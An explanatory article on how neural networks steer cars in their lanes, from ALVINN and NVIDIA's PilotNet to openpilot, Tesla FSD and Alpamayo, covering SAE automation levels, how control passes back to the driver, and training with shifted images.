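# Neural networks that keep a car in its lane, and the return of control to the human driver

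## Steering automation and the driver's remaining role

A lane-keeping system steers a road vehicle to keep it in its lane. Engineers have built such systems with neural networks since the late 1980s, often by training the networks to copy human drivers. As of 2026, some driver-assistance software also changes lanes, takes exits and turns at junctions. Most cars with such software still need a driver to notice when the steering goes wrong or respond to a signal to take over.

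### Steering, speed and route

Steering moves a car sideways within a lane or between lanes, speed control works the accelerator and brake, and route choice determines which roads to take. Carmakers automated these separately and then began to combine them. Adaptive cruise control only holds a set speed and a gap to the car in front, and lane centring only steers. Traffic jam assist, an example in the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, does both in slow motorway queues. SAE International (2016), the engineering body whose standard J3016 supplies most of the field's vocabulary, excludes decisions about "whether, when and where to travel" from what it calls the dynamic driving task. A system can therefore perform this entire task while a person or a navigation program chooses the destination.

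Lane-keeping handles only part of a motorway journey. It can steer while the car cruises in one lane, and it can follow the curve of a slip road, but joining the traffic requires finding a gap, matching the speed of the surrounding cars and crossing a line, which lane-keeping is designed to prevent. Passing a lorry also means crossing a line, so the driver or other software has to decide to move out, check that the gap is free, and let lane-keeping resume in the new lane. At an exit, staying in the lane and leaving it are both good steering, and the right choice depends only on the destination. At the junction at the end of the ramp, the lane markings often stop, the wheel has to turn much further than on a motorway, and the car may have to wait for a light or for crossing traffic.

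Cruising makes up nearly all of the journey's distance. If joining, passing, the exit and the junction take up 1.5 km of a 50 km trip, lane-keeping alone could steer the car for 97 per cent of the distance while covering only one of the journey's five stages.

Bierenkoven's *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* describes a newer Mercedes-Benz system, MB.Drive Assist Pro. Once the driver enters an address and presses a button, it assists with motorway entry and exit, merging, lane changes and turns at intersections. The driver still has to watch the road throughout. Selected owners in California get the system from December 2026, and the rest of the United States gets it in spring 2027.

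### Learning to steer from a human driver

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input is a camera image, which a computer stores as a grid of numbers, with one or more numbers for the brightness of each point. The network passes these to a layer of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, applies a fixed rule to the total (for example, "if it is below zero, output zero") and passes one number on to the next layer. The last layer's output represents a steering angle, or a path that a separate controller then follows. The weights determine what the network does, and in a new network they are random, so the steering is effectively random too.

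Training replaces the random weights with useful ones, using examples that pair an input with a correct answer. For example, one recorded image might show a road bending gently left, with a correct steering angle of 3 degrees left. If the untrained network outputs 1 degree right, its error is 4 degrees. A training program works out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have reduced that error, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. It then moves on to another image. After very many corrections, the outputs are close to the correct answers. If the examples were varied enough, the network also produces sensible outputs for images that were not in the training set.

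For steering, a person can supply the correct answers. In imitation learning, also called behaviour cloning, a human drives while a computer records each camera image and the angle of the steering wheel at that moment. Let x be an image, a the recorded angle, and f(x) the network's output. Training adjusts the network's weights to minimise the sum of (f(x) − a)² over all the recorded moments. The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network* more loosely describes ALVINN, an early steering network built at the university, as learning "by watching a person drive".

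This approach is attractive because nobody has to specify what a lane is. An hour of ordinary driving yields thousands of training examples and requires only the driver's time. The same method works for white lines, kerbs or the edge of a dirt track.

The formula measures distance from the human driver's action, which is not quite the same as danger. An error of 2 degrees adds the same amount to the sum on an empty straight road as it does beside a concrete barrier. The recording also leaves out the driver's reasons, so drifting right to make room for a motorcycle may look very similar to drifting right to take the next exit.

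### Who watches the road and who responds

SAE's standard sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (a system that can drive wherever a person could). The relevant levels here are 2, 3 and 4, at which the system controls both steering and speed while it is on. These three levels differ in what they leave the human to do.

| Level | Who watches the road | Who responds when the system cannot go on |
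|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver, constantly | The driver, at once, with or without a warning |
| 3 | The system, within set conditions | The driver, after a takeover request |
| 4 | The system, within set conditions | The system |

A Level 2 driver supervises the system. According to Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, which lays out SAE's division of roles, this driver decides when the system should be on, intervenes as necessary and takes over the whole driving task immediately when required. A Level 3 driver may stop supervising but must stay available to take over. Unlike at Level 2, the handover is not immediate, so an inattentive driver gets some time to prepare, according to CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021). A Level 4 system does not rely on a driver to take over.

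SAE International treats driving and coping with failure as separate functions, which helps distinguish Level 3 from Level 4. A Level 3 system can do all the driving within its conditions, such as certain roads, speeds or weather. However, it may be unable in some situations to bring the car to a safe state after a fault or when those conditions end, so a person must be ready to take over.

Automation levels apply to individual features rather than to the whole car. According to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, one vehicle may have several features at different levels, and the level at any moment is that of the feature in use. A driver could therefore, in principle, be allowed to look away from the road on one stretch of motorway and have to supervise on the next.

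Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is the best-known Level 2 product. It changes lanes and makes turns but requires a driver to monitor the road, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, and Tesla added "Supervised" to the name after California regulators accused it of misleading customers. Tesla has said that customers' cars could run without supervision from the second quarter of 2027, but only inside the zones of the company's own taxi service, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*. Tesla has also promoted FSD to elderly drivers. Brian White, an injury lawyer whom Osmonbekov interviewed, objected that slow reactions, poor sight or failing memory make a person "a poor backup for the software". This is a lawyer's opinion, not a research finding, but it follows from the definition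 of Level 2, in which the system handles the car and the driver must still watch the road, which takes eyesight and attention.

Level 3 systems suffered setbacks in Europe in 2026. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reported in April that BMW was dropping its Level 3 system from the updated 7 Series and that Mercedes-Benz would probably drop its own system, Drive Pilot, from two models. The analysts blamed cost, weak demand and slow regulation. Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* confirms that Mercedes-Benz then left Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class and EQS. The company is working on a successor but has not announced a date.

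The clearest current example is the Level 3 version of the Arcfox Alpha S, a saloon from the Chinese carmaker BAIC. It won approval in December 2025 and began pilot operation on designated routes the following month. The fleet had covered more than 150,000 km by 16 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese smart cars accelerate from test track to commercial competition* (2026). In Beijing the car keeps to a single lane at up to 80 km/h. According to People's Daily's *China makes significant progress toward commercial application of autonomous driving*, the driver may look away briefly while the system is driving, but may not close their eyes for long, unbuckle or leave the seat. In February an executive at Changan, the other carmaker with an approved model, said that private buyers could not yet have such cars but could book a ride in one, as AFPBB News' *中国の自動運転技術の商業化応用に向けた決定的な一歩* reported.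 BYD, a larger rival, is still testing and has talked of commercial Level 3 in 2028, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026).

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, operates at Level 4 and on a much larger scale. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day, using data that the state regulator publishes. Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that Waymo was by then open to the public in 14 cities. A passenger in the back seat has no part in the driving. Tesla's Cybercab, which entered commercial service in Austin in September 2026, has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, according to *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), a notice from NHTSA,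 the US road-safety regulator.

A system with a higher automation level can handle a narrower range of manoeuvres. The Level 3 Arcfox keeps to one lane of selected expressways, while the Level 2 Mercedes system assists all the way from the slip road to the junction. Mercedes-Benz deliberately chose the wider range over the higher level. Its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, conceded that Drive Pilot had come too early, and Auto.cz attributes the problem to operating conditions so narrow that customers got too little use from it. Carmakers are therefore extending automated steering to places where lane-keeping stops, mainly at Level 2, where the driver must watch the road at all times.

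### How control changes hands

Control returns to the driver in one of three ways: the driver takes over without being prompted, the system prompts the driver to take over, or the system disengages. These differ mostly in whether the driver or the system detects the problem, and how early.

Engadget's *Hands-on (and off) with Mercedes-Benz's upcoming MB.Drive Assist Pro system* describes a driver stepping in without being prompted. The reviewer was testing the hands-free motorway feature in a large SUV when the system failed to detect a car coming up fast in the left lane and began to move into that car's path. The reviewer intervened by grabbing the wheel. An intervention is any action by which a human takes back some control from the system. This one depended entirely on the reviewer's attention, because the system cannot warn the driver about a car it has not detected.

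An intervention can be brief. The same reviewer notes that with General Motors' Super Cruise, a driver can take the wheel, change lanes and let go again, whereas the Mercedes often needed 10 to 20 seconds before hands-free driving could resume. Two systems could therefore have the same number of interventions but leave the human steering for very different lengths of time.

When the system does recognise a limit in time, it can issue a takeover request (SAE's term is "request to intervene"), a signal that tells the driver to resume control. Level 3 depends on this signal because it permits the driver to look elsewhere until the signal comes. The cause may be outside the car or inside it. The Arcfox, for example, issues a request when it detects that the driver's eyes have been shut too long or that the seat belt is off. The takeover is the whole process of resuming control, from first noticing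 the need to stable manual driving, so a driver who has grasped the wheel but has not yet worked out why the alarm sounded is still in the middle of it.

A system can also drop out with little or no notice. A disengagement is the moment the system stops controlling the vehicle, whether the driver switches it off or the software shuts itself off. Reviewers use the word more loosely. Engadget's reviewer complains of "frequent disengagements" in which the SUV suddenly demanded hands on the wheel with little going on around it. These were takeover requests if the car kept steering until the driver took the wheel, and disengagements in the strict sense if it did not. A driver with half a second to react may be unable to tell which is happening.

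A takeover request is useless if it comes too late for the driver to act. NHTSA has been examining nine crashes in which Teslas were running FSD in sun glare, fog or dust. Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that, according to NHTSA investigators, the software did not detect the poor visibility and alerted drivers only just before impact. In a separate NHTSA inquiry into traffic violations, many drivers told the agency that their cars had given no warning before behaving erratically, according to Ott's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*. Drivers who have just crashed have reasons to say this, and the visibility inquiry could still close without finding a defect. Even so, both sets of reports describe a situation that Level 2 leaves to the driver, who must notice that the system is failing and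 take over without a timely warning.

None of this is visible in the share of distance or time during which the system steered, a figure that developers of steering systems have liked to quote. In 1995 a computer steered a Carnegie Mellon minivan for nearly all of a drive across the United States while its crew worked the pedals, and high percentages have impressed people ever since. If a system steers for 99 per cent of a one-hour drive, the human steers for the remaining 36 seconds. Those could be one unhurried turn at the end of an exit ramp, or a dozen three-second grabs at the wheel, each to avoid a collision. With a Level 2 system, the driver had to watch for the full hour in either case. A high percentage alone therefore doesn't show when a human is needed or whether the human will be ready.

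## How a neural network turns a road image into a steering command

A steering network repeats its calculation for every camera image, many times a second. Early networks had thousands of weights, and current ones have billions. The small ones are easier to explain because a reader can follow the calculation from a single image to the steering command.

### One frame through ALVINN

ALVINN, designed by Pomerleau, steered the Navlab, a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon. His paper *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a version with only five units between the image and the output.

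The software first shrinks the camera picture to a grid of 30 by 32 points, or 960 brightness values. Each of the five middle units, called hidden units, receives all 960 values and passes one number to each of 30 output units. Each connection has one weight, so the network has 960 × 5 + 5 × 30 = 4,950 weights, not counting any constant that a unit adds to its total.

The 30 output units form a row of steering directions, from sharp left through straight ahead to sharp right. For a typical image, several neighbouring units respond and form a hill of activation. The program finds the most active unit and calculates the centre of mass of the hill around it, which is the average position of those units weighted by their activation. If units 20 and 21 both output 0.98, and units 19 and 22 both output 0.80, the centre of mass is 20.5, so the van steers halfway between the directions of units 20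 and 21. Picking the most active unit would have limited ALVINN to 30 fixed directions. The system processed 25 images a second, and the van drove at up to 20 mph, its top speed.

For training, Pomerleau took the human driver's steering direction as correct and converted it into a target for every output unit:

x_i = exp(−d_i² / 10)

Here x_i is the activation that unit i should have, and d_i is the distance from unit i to the correct direction, counted in units. Pomerleau found the constant 10 by experiment; a larger number would make the hill wider. Suppose the correct direction falls exactly halfway between two units. The nearest unit on each side is then half a unit away, the next is one and a half units away, and so on:

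| Distance d_i | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d_i² / 10 | 0.025 | 0.225 | 0.625 | 1.225 | 2.025 | 3.025 | 4.225 |
| Target x_i | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Each target applies to two units, one on either side of the correct direction.

Pomerleau used a hill of target values rather than setting one unit to 1 and the other 29 to 0, because a single correct unit would require abrupt changes in the network's output for tiny differences between images. If the road shifted slightly in the picture and the correct direction moved from 17.4 to 17.6, the target for unit 17 would drop from 1 to 0 and the target for unit 18 would jump from 0 to 1. With a hill, the target for unit 17 falls only from 0.98 to 0.96, the target for unit 18 rises by the same amount, and no target changes by more than about 0.05. Similar images therefore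 have similar targets, which a network of weighted sums can learn much more easily. The hill also gives small mistakes a smaller error than large ones, because a hill that is one place off still overlaps most of the target. With a single correct unit, a response one place too far left would produce the same error as a response fifteen places too far left.

The first version of ALVINN, which Pomerleau reported in *ALVINN*, was larger, with 29 hidden units and 45 direction units. It took in a coarse laser scan of nearby obstacles along with the camera image. It was already trained to produce a hill of activation across the direction units, but it steered by the single highest unit. On simulated road images not used in training, its answer was within two units of the correct one about 90 per cent of the time. When Pomerleau replaced the laser scan with a constant, obstacle-free one, the driving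 got no worse, and the five-unit version has no laser input.

Nobody specified which features either version should detect, so Pomerleau examined the weights to find out what the hidden units had learned, which depended on the training roads. When the roads all had the same width, a typical hidden unit responded to a whole road in one of a few positions, such as slightly left or slightly right of centre. When the widths varied, a typical unit responded only to the left edge of the road. Because the left edge alone doesn't show how far away the middle of the road is, that unit supported a broad range of steering directions, and other units that responded to the right edge narrowed the range. In the five-unit version, training on a two-lane highway produced diagonal bands of weights that matched the yellow centre line and the white line at the right edge. On single-lane roads without such lines,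 the units responded to road edges and road-shaped patches of even brightness.

### NVIDIA's 2016 network

In ALVINN, every hidden unit has a separate weight for every point in the image. A unit trained to respond to a white line in the lower left does not respond to the same line in the lower right. Convolutional networks fix this by sliding small grids of weights, for example 5 by 5, across the whole image. Each grid produces a map of where a certain pattern occurs, and later layers detect patterns in those maps.

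In 2003, the US defence research agency DARPA funded DAVE, a six-month project that tried such a network on a 50-centimetre model car with two cameras. The network learned from a person steering the car by remote control. Bojarski, Chen and colleagues recall in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) that the car could drive for tens of metres across a construction site littered with debris, and that it tended to drive towards the sun when it was low. In complex surroundings, the car crashed about every 20 metres.

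Two of DAVE's engineers joined the chip company NVIDIA in 2015 and helped build a version for full-sized cars, DAVE-2, later renamed PilotNet. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes a network of nine layers. The first rescales the image values by a fixed, hand-written rule. Next come five convolutional layers, then three layers in which every unit connects to every unit of the layer before, as in ALVINN. The network has about 27 million connections but only about 250,000 adjustable weights, because the sliding grids reuse the same weights all over the image. By March 2016 the team had recorded about 72 hours of human driving, and they trained the network only on stretches where the driver stayed in a lane.

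DAVE-2 replaces ALVINN's row of output units with a single number, 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. The turning radius is the radius of the circle the car would trace if the steering wheel stayed where it was. A motorway bend with a radius of 1,000 metres gives 0.001, and a street corner with a radius of 20 metres gives 0.05. The number is negative for left turns and positive for right turns.

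Using r itself would cause trouble on straight roads, where the turning radius is infinite. When a car goes from a very slight left turn to a very slight right turn, r falls towards minus infinity, then jumps to plus infinity and falls again, although the wheel has barely moved. Meanwhile, 1/r passes smoothly from −0.001 through 0 to 0.001. As with ALVINN's hill, a small change in the image requires only a small change in the output.

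The team chose a turning radius over a steering angle so that the output would not depend on the car. To follow a curve with a radius of 100 metres, a car with 2.7 metres between its axles has to turn its front wheels by about 1.5 degrees, and a lorry with 6 metres between its axles by about 3.4 degrees. The inverse of the radius, 1/r, is 0.01 per metre for both.

Pomerleau could recognise a road edge by looking at five sets of weights in ALVINN, but a network with a quarter of a million weights needs a different method. Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, traced the strongest responses in each layer back to the points in the image that produced them. The highlighted areas included lane markings, the lower parts of parked cars on streets without markings, and the grass at the edge of the road.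 The lines of a pedestrian crossing, which run across the direction of travel, were not highlighted.

To test whether the highlighted areas affected the steering, the team moved only those areas sideways and left the rest of each image in place. The steering output changed almost as much as when they moved the entire image. Moving only the background had a much smaller effect. These results are medians over 200 images, so they show what the network normally relies on. They are weaker evidence about the rare image in which a patch of background pulls the car off course, as the low sun did with DAVE.

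### Why the output became a path

By 2020, PilotNet produced a trajectory instead of a steering value, and a separate controller followed this path ahead. The training target for each image was a list of 100 points in three dimensions, spaced one metre apart and measured from the car. At 100 km/h, a car covers those 100 metres in 3.6 seconds.

Bojarski and colleagues explain that the same steering command can produce different paths, depending on the car's handling, the road surface and the road's sideways slope. On a sloping road, a car that holds its wheel at the "correct" angle may drift out of the centre of its lane. A controller that has a path to follow can compare the car's actual position with the intended one and turn the wheel as much as that car needs, so the network can use the same output for a heavy SUV and a small hatchback.

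A path also shows what the car is about to do. A value of 1/r describes only the present curve, so an observer cannot tell from it whether the car is about to follow the road or leave it. A separate obstacle detector can check whether any of the path's 100 points lies inside a parked lorry, and other software can compare the path with a map. PilotNet also began to provide several paths for different manoeuvres, so that a navigation program can choose between them.

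The change made some of the driving depend on a controller outside the network, and faults in one part could hide faults in the other. When the team made the controller follow the paths more closely, flaws in the paths became visible, and overall performance sometimes fell for a while. The network also moved away from pure imitation, because its target path was the middle of the lane as human labellers had marked it, rather than the line the driver had taken.

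### Driving models in 2026

openpilot, a later open-source Level 2 system from comma.ai that works with many production cars, outputs a command directly instead of handing a path to a controller as PilotNet does. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes two networks that run one after the other. The first condenses the images from a narrow and a wide forward camera into a short list of numbers. The second is a small transformer, the kind of network that also underlies chatbots, which calculates how much each item in a sequence should count. It takes in the lists from the last two seconds, since a single image does not show how fast anything is moving, and outputs a desired curvature (1/r), a desired acceleration and a predicted trajectory.

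This brings back the problem that cars respond differently to the same command. comma.ai deals with it by simulating slow steering, wind and other disturbances in training, and by running extra software in the car. The company's release note *openpilot 0.9.9* describes a new program that measures how long each car takes to respond to a steering command, because the delay varies even between cars of the same model. At first the program ran only as a trial, without affecting the driving.

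Much of the software around openpilot's networks is ordinary code. In the field test that Goff and colleagues report, the network steered while a conventional adaptive cruise control set the speed, using radar and a detector for the car ahead. The 2026 release, *openpilot 0.11*, improved the learned speed control, which drivers can select as "Experimental mode", but kept the conventional cruise control as an alternative. It also kept a fallback that relies on detecting the car in front. Separate safety checks compare values with fixed thresholds that training cannot change. According to *openpilot Documentation*, the code that enforces these thresholds is in a component called panda, written in the programming language C.

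Tesla's system takes in far more data. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI team, described it in a talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026). One large network receives camera video, sound, maps, the navigation route and the car's own motion, and puts out the next steering and acceleration commands. Elluswamy illustrated the scale with round numbers, which he said were not the exact configuration and which wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025) sets out in more detail. Seven cameras, each taking 36 five-megapixel images a second for 30 seconds, produce about 38 billion pixels. Grouping these into patches of 5 by 5 leaves 1.5 billion pieces of input, and the other sources bring the total to roughly 2 billion. The network must reduce all of this to two numbers. With so much input, it can easily learn a coincidence,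 such as braking when branches move, because the two happened together in the training data.

FSD v15, which Tesla began to release in November 2026, uses a model with about 3 billion parameters (weights) to output driving actions, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v15’s ‘Reality View’ has one complaint* (2026). The driver also sees a realistic generated video of the car's surroundings. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) reports that, according to Tesla, the network that drives the car also generates this video. Teslarati reports more specifically that a separate model of about 1 billion parameters generates the video, and that the two models share only the part that processes the camera images. If so, the shared part has registered any pedestrian who appears on the screen, but the driving model could still take too little account of that pedestrian.

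It is harder to tell how much hand-written code remains in Tesla's system than in openpilot, because Tesla has described its system in talks, posts and release notes instead of publishing the code. The release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) describe a feature that slows the car for speed cameras. If the driver cancels the slowdown twice at the same camera, the car saves the location and stops slowing there, which is almost certainly a rule that a programmer wrote. Route choice is only partly learned. In v15, the network learns from the fleet's route preferences at the start and end of a trip, and Tesla plans to extend this to the whole route.

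NVIDIA's Alpamayo models are vision-language-action models, which take in images and produce both text and an action. The first, *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), combined written reasoning with trajectory prediction, mainly to handle rare and dangerous situations. It takes in images from several cameras, the car's recent motion and a text prompt. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the model first writes a short "chain of causation" that links a driving decision to its causes, such as slowing down because a cyclist is moving out. A second part, the action expert, then uses the language model's internal results for the images and text to produce the trajectory.

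The action expert starts with random numbers and turns them into a driving plan step by step. In training, the program takes a correct plan a, which is a series of accelerations and curvatures, and mixes it with random noise ε:

z_t = (1 − t)ε + t·a

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the correct plan. The network learns to estimate a − ε, the direction from the noise to the plan. On the road it starts with fresh noise and takes several small steps in the direction it estimates. This method suits situations with more than one good answer. If human drivers sometimes passed an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, a network that outputs one number and minimises squared error would tend towards the average, which leads straight into the obstacle. A network that starts from noise can arrive at either route.

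Ordinary geometry then converts the plan into a path. In a tenth of a second, a car travelling at 20 metres per second with a curvature of 0.002 moves 2 metres forward and turns by 0.004 radians, or about a quarter of a degree. Adding up such steps gives the trajectory. Alpamayo's network therefore produces curvatures, as DAVE-2 did, but the final output is a path, as in PilotNet. Other software then makes the car follow the path.

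The written reasoning is useful only if it matches what the car does. The basic training measures errors in the text and the action separately, so a model could write "stop for the pedestrian" and still produce a plan to keep going. *Alpamayo-R1* added a round of training that rewarded agreement between the text and the plan. This makes agreement more likely, but the text is still not a reliable record of why the car moved as it did.

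The size of these models is a practical obstacle. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* presents Alpamayo 2 Super, which has 32 billion parameters, about three times as many as its predecessors. Besides trajectories and text, it outputs broad decisions, such as "yield", "change lane" or "stop", for other planning software to use. One use NVIDIA proposes is as a teacher model, whose outputs help train a smaller model that can run in a car.

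### One network or several parts

The older way to build a self-driving car is modular. One program finds the lanes, vehicles and people in the images, a second predicts where the vehicles and people will go, a third plans a path, and a fourth moves the controls. Programmers decide what each part passes to the next, such as a list of vehicles with their positions and speeds.

Systems that tracked features chosen by their programmers, such as painted lines, had an early lead. A German system by Ernst Dickmanns reached 60 mph on the autobahn, while ALVINN drove at 20 mph. Pomerleau replied that Dickmanns had given up generality for this speed, and that the van was the main limit on ALVINN's speed. ALVINN needed a separately trained network for each kind of road, but it could learn a dirt track or a cycle path from a few minutes of driving, whereas a programmer would have had to work out again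 which features mattered on each kind of road and how to find them.

The best reason for end-to-end design is that a fixed interface discards information before anyone knows whether it will matter. Elluswamy's example is a group of chickens waiting to cross a road and a group of geese resting on one. Both might appear in a list of objects as "birds, stationary", but a driver should wait for the chickens and go around the geese. Programmers could add a category for what a bird intends, but they would then need another for the next odd case. In an end-to-end network, training can adjust everything between the camera and the wheel, so the network can keep whatever information helps it drive. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes Elluswamy as saying that the corrections flow "all the way from controls to sensor inputs". Bojarski and colleagues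 made a related point in 2016, when they argued that people choose lane detection as a goal because it is easy to understand, and that doing it well does not guarantee the best steering.

The best reason for using modules is that they help engineers show that the car is safe. If engineers know which objects were in a scene, they can check whether the perception module found them all, and after a failure they can tell whether the car missed a pedestrian or detected the pedestrian but planned badly. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, said that a single large model makes it easy to get started but is "wildly inadequate to go to full autonomy safely and at scale".

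Elluswamy answers that an end-to-end network can also produce outputs that people can check, such as detected vehicles, traffic lights, road boundaries or an explanation in words. These outputs help with debugging, but checking them gives weaker evidence than testing a module in a modular system, where the planner acts on the output that the engineers tested. In openpilot, for example, the first network predicts lane lines but the steering never uses them, so the lines on the screen can be correct while the steering is wrong.

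Sources also disagree about speed. Elluswamy lists a predictable response time as one advantage of end-to-end design, while Understanding AI lists slow and unpredictable responses as a drawback of large single models. Both can be right, because they are describing different networks. A network that does the same calculations for every image takes the same time for each, while a model that writes out its reasoning word by word takes longer when it writes more. At 100 km/h, a car travels 2.8 metres in every tenth of a second. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) describes how Alpamayo limits the delay by computing the whole motion plan in parallel instead of word by word. The model still has to produce its reasoning before it computes the plan.

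In practice, the two camps' systems have become more alike. Waymo's cars now use three learned modules. One combines camera images with lidar, which measures distances with laser light, to locate objects quickly and precisely. Another, built with Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic around a crash. The third uses the results of both to choose what the car should do. Waymo trains the three together, so when the final decision is wrong, training also adjusts the first two. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo points out that "end-to-end" describes how engineers train a network and does not rule out modules. Understanding AI suggests that Tesla and its British rival Wayve may play down the modules in their own systems; a diagram of Wayve's system includes a "safety expert sub-system". Even NVIDIA's PilotNet group, which argued firmly against hand-made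 interfaces, recommended using its network as one component among others, with additional sensors and maps.

The remaining dispute is whether a system should have points where people can read and test what passes through, and how much performance is worth giving up for them. Waymo has the stronger record of driving without anyone at the wheel. Tesla's driverless taxis were running in three Texas cities by June, while the 1.3 million customer cars with its software still needed a supervising driver. Waymo's record shows that jointly trained modules can drive without a human. It is much weaker evidence that a single network cannot, because Waymo's cars also carry lidar and Tesla's do not. Lidar measures distances directly, which is an advantage whatever the design of the network.

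## How the network learns to correct its own drift

Careful drivers stay close to the middle of the lane, so recordings of their driving contain almost no images taken from a car that has strayed. A network trained only on these recordings learns to steer from the middle of the lane but learns very little about how to return to it. Its steering is always slightly off, and each error moves the car, so the next camera image shows the road from a less familiar position and the network's next output is likely to be worse. A program that labels photographs doesn't have this problem because mislabeling one photograph doesn't affect the next.

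If the driver swerved on purpose, the recording would contain the missing images, but the network would learn to imitate the swerves away from the centre as well as the returns.

### Shifted images in ALVINN

At first, ALVINN's training involved no human driving. Pomerleau used 1,200 computer-generated road scenes, each paired with the correct steering direction. The scenes took about six hours to generate, and a network trained on them became confused when the test road had sharper curves than the artificial ones. He then switched to training the network while a person drove the van, which meant he had to deal with the missing recoveries. Each training cycle had five steps:

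1. The computer takes one camera image and notes the driver's steering direction.
2. It makes 14 altered copies. Seven show the road as if the van were further left and seven as if it were further right, in steps of 0.25 metres, so the largest shift is 1.75 metres.
3. It changes the steering direction for each copy so that the van would return to the driver's path.
4. It adds the original and the 14 copies to a stored set of 200 images and removes 15 old ones.
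5. It goes through all 200 images once and adjusts the network's weights.

When a van moves sideways, the road just in front of the bumper moves a long way in the image, while a hill on the horizon hardly moves. The software therefore shifted points at the bottom of the image more than those near the top.

The corrected steering came from simple geometry. Pomerleau, in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, assumed that the driver was aiming at a point a fixed distance ahead, and calculated the steering that would take the displaced van to the same point. If the point is L metres away and the van is d metres to one side of the line towards it, the van must follow a curve of

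1/r = 2d / L²

where r is the turning radius in metres. With L = 20 and d = 1, this gives 0.005, a gentle turn with a radius of 200 metres. With d = 0.25, the radius is 800 metres. The training set therefore contained a graded series of corrections, although nobody had driven badly to produce them.

The stored set of 200 images also kept the network from forgetting how to steer through curves. A network that trains only on the latest images gradually loses that ability on a long straight road and ends up always steering straight ahead. Storing old images helps only if the program is selective about which ones it deletes. ALVINN went through about 50 cycles in five minutes, or one every six seconds. If the 15 new images in each cycle had replaced the oldest 15, the set would have lost every image of a curve after less than a minute and a half of straight road.

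In each cycle, Pomerleau's program removed the ten images on which the network's error was lowest, plus five chosen at random. On a straight road, the low-error images are mostly of straight road, so the images of curves tend to stay. The random removals help clear out the human driver's mistakes. If the driver briefly steers the wrong way, the network's error on that image stays high, and a rule based only on error would never remove it. With random removal, an image outside the lowest ten has about a 1 in 38 chance of being removed each cycle.

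In those five minutes, the van covered only about 540 metres at 4 mph. The trained network could then drive that stretch and parts of the road it had not seen.

*Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks* describes copies that were rotated as well as shifted, by random amounts of up to 6 degrees and 1.25 metres. It also describes a different replacement rule, under which each new image replaced an old one with a similar steering direction, so images of a straight stretch mostly replaced images of other straight stretches. In one test, a network learned to drive along a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on its right. When Pomerleau sent the van back the other way, it swerved from side to side, because the network had relied mainly on the ditch, which was now on the left. The shifted copies did not prevent this failure because they, too, had all shown the ditch on the right.

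### NVIDIA's three cameras and a robot on a bicycle path

Bojarski and colleagues at NVIDIA took some of their off-centre images directly, using three cameras behind the windscreen of the recording car. The left and right cameras captured roughly what the central one would have seen if the car had been further to that side. For all other positions, and for every rotation, software warped the image from the nearest camera. The engineers paired each altered image with the steering that would bring the car back to the right position and direction within two seconds.

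The team drew the size of each shift and rotation at random from a bell curve centred on zero, with twice the spread they had measured in human drivers. They later put the typical human deviation from the lane centre at about 20 cm. By that estimate, about 95 per cent of the simulated shifts would be smaller than 80 cm. The training data therefore contained many small errors and a few large ones. The team also included more curves than ordinary driving contains, to counter a bias towards driving straight.

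The rotations proved essential. Before the group had a car that a computer could steer, it tested its network on a Husky, a small wheeled robot, on a bicycle path near its New Jersey office. The robot followed the path for a few tens of metres and then drifted off. The engineers suspected that the network had learned to recover from being in the wrong place but not from pointing the wrong way. Bojarski and colleagues recount that the robot stayed on the path after they added rotated images with matching steering corrections.

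A car in the middle of its lane can still be about to leave it if the car is pointing to one side. At 20 metres per second, a car angled 2 degrees off the lane's direction moves sideways by 0.7 metres every second. A car recovering from a shift also has to turn towards the centre and then straighten up when it gets there, and a network that has seen only shifted images has no examples of straightening up. To make rotated images, the software only had to slide the whole image left or right, because turning on the spot moves near and far objects by about the same amount in the picture.

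### How errors build up over a drive

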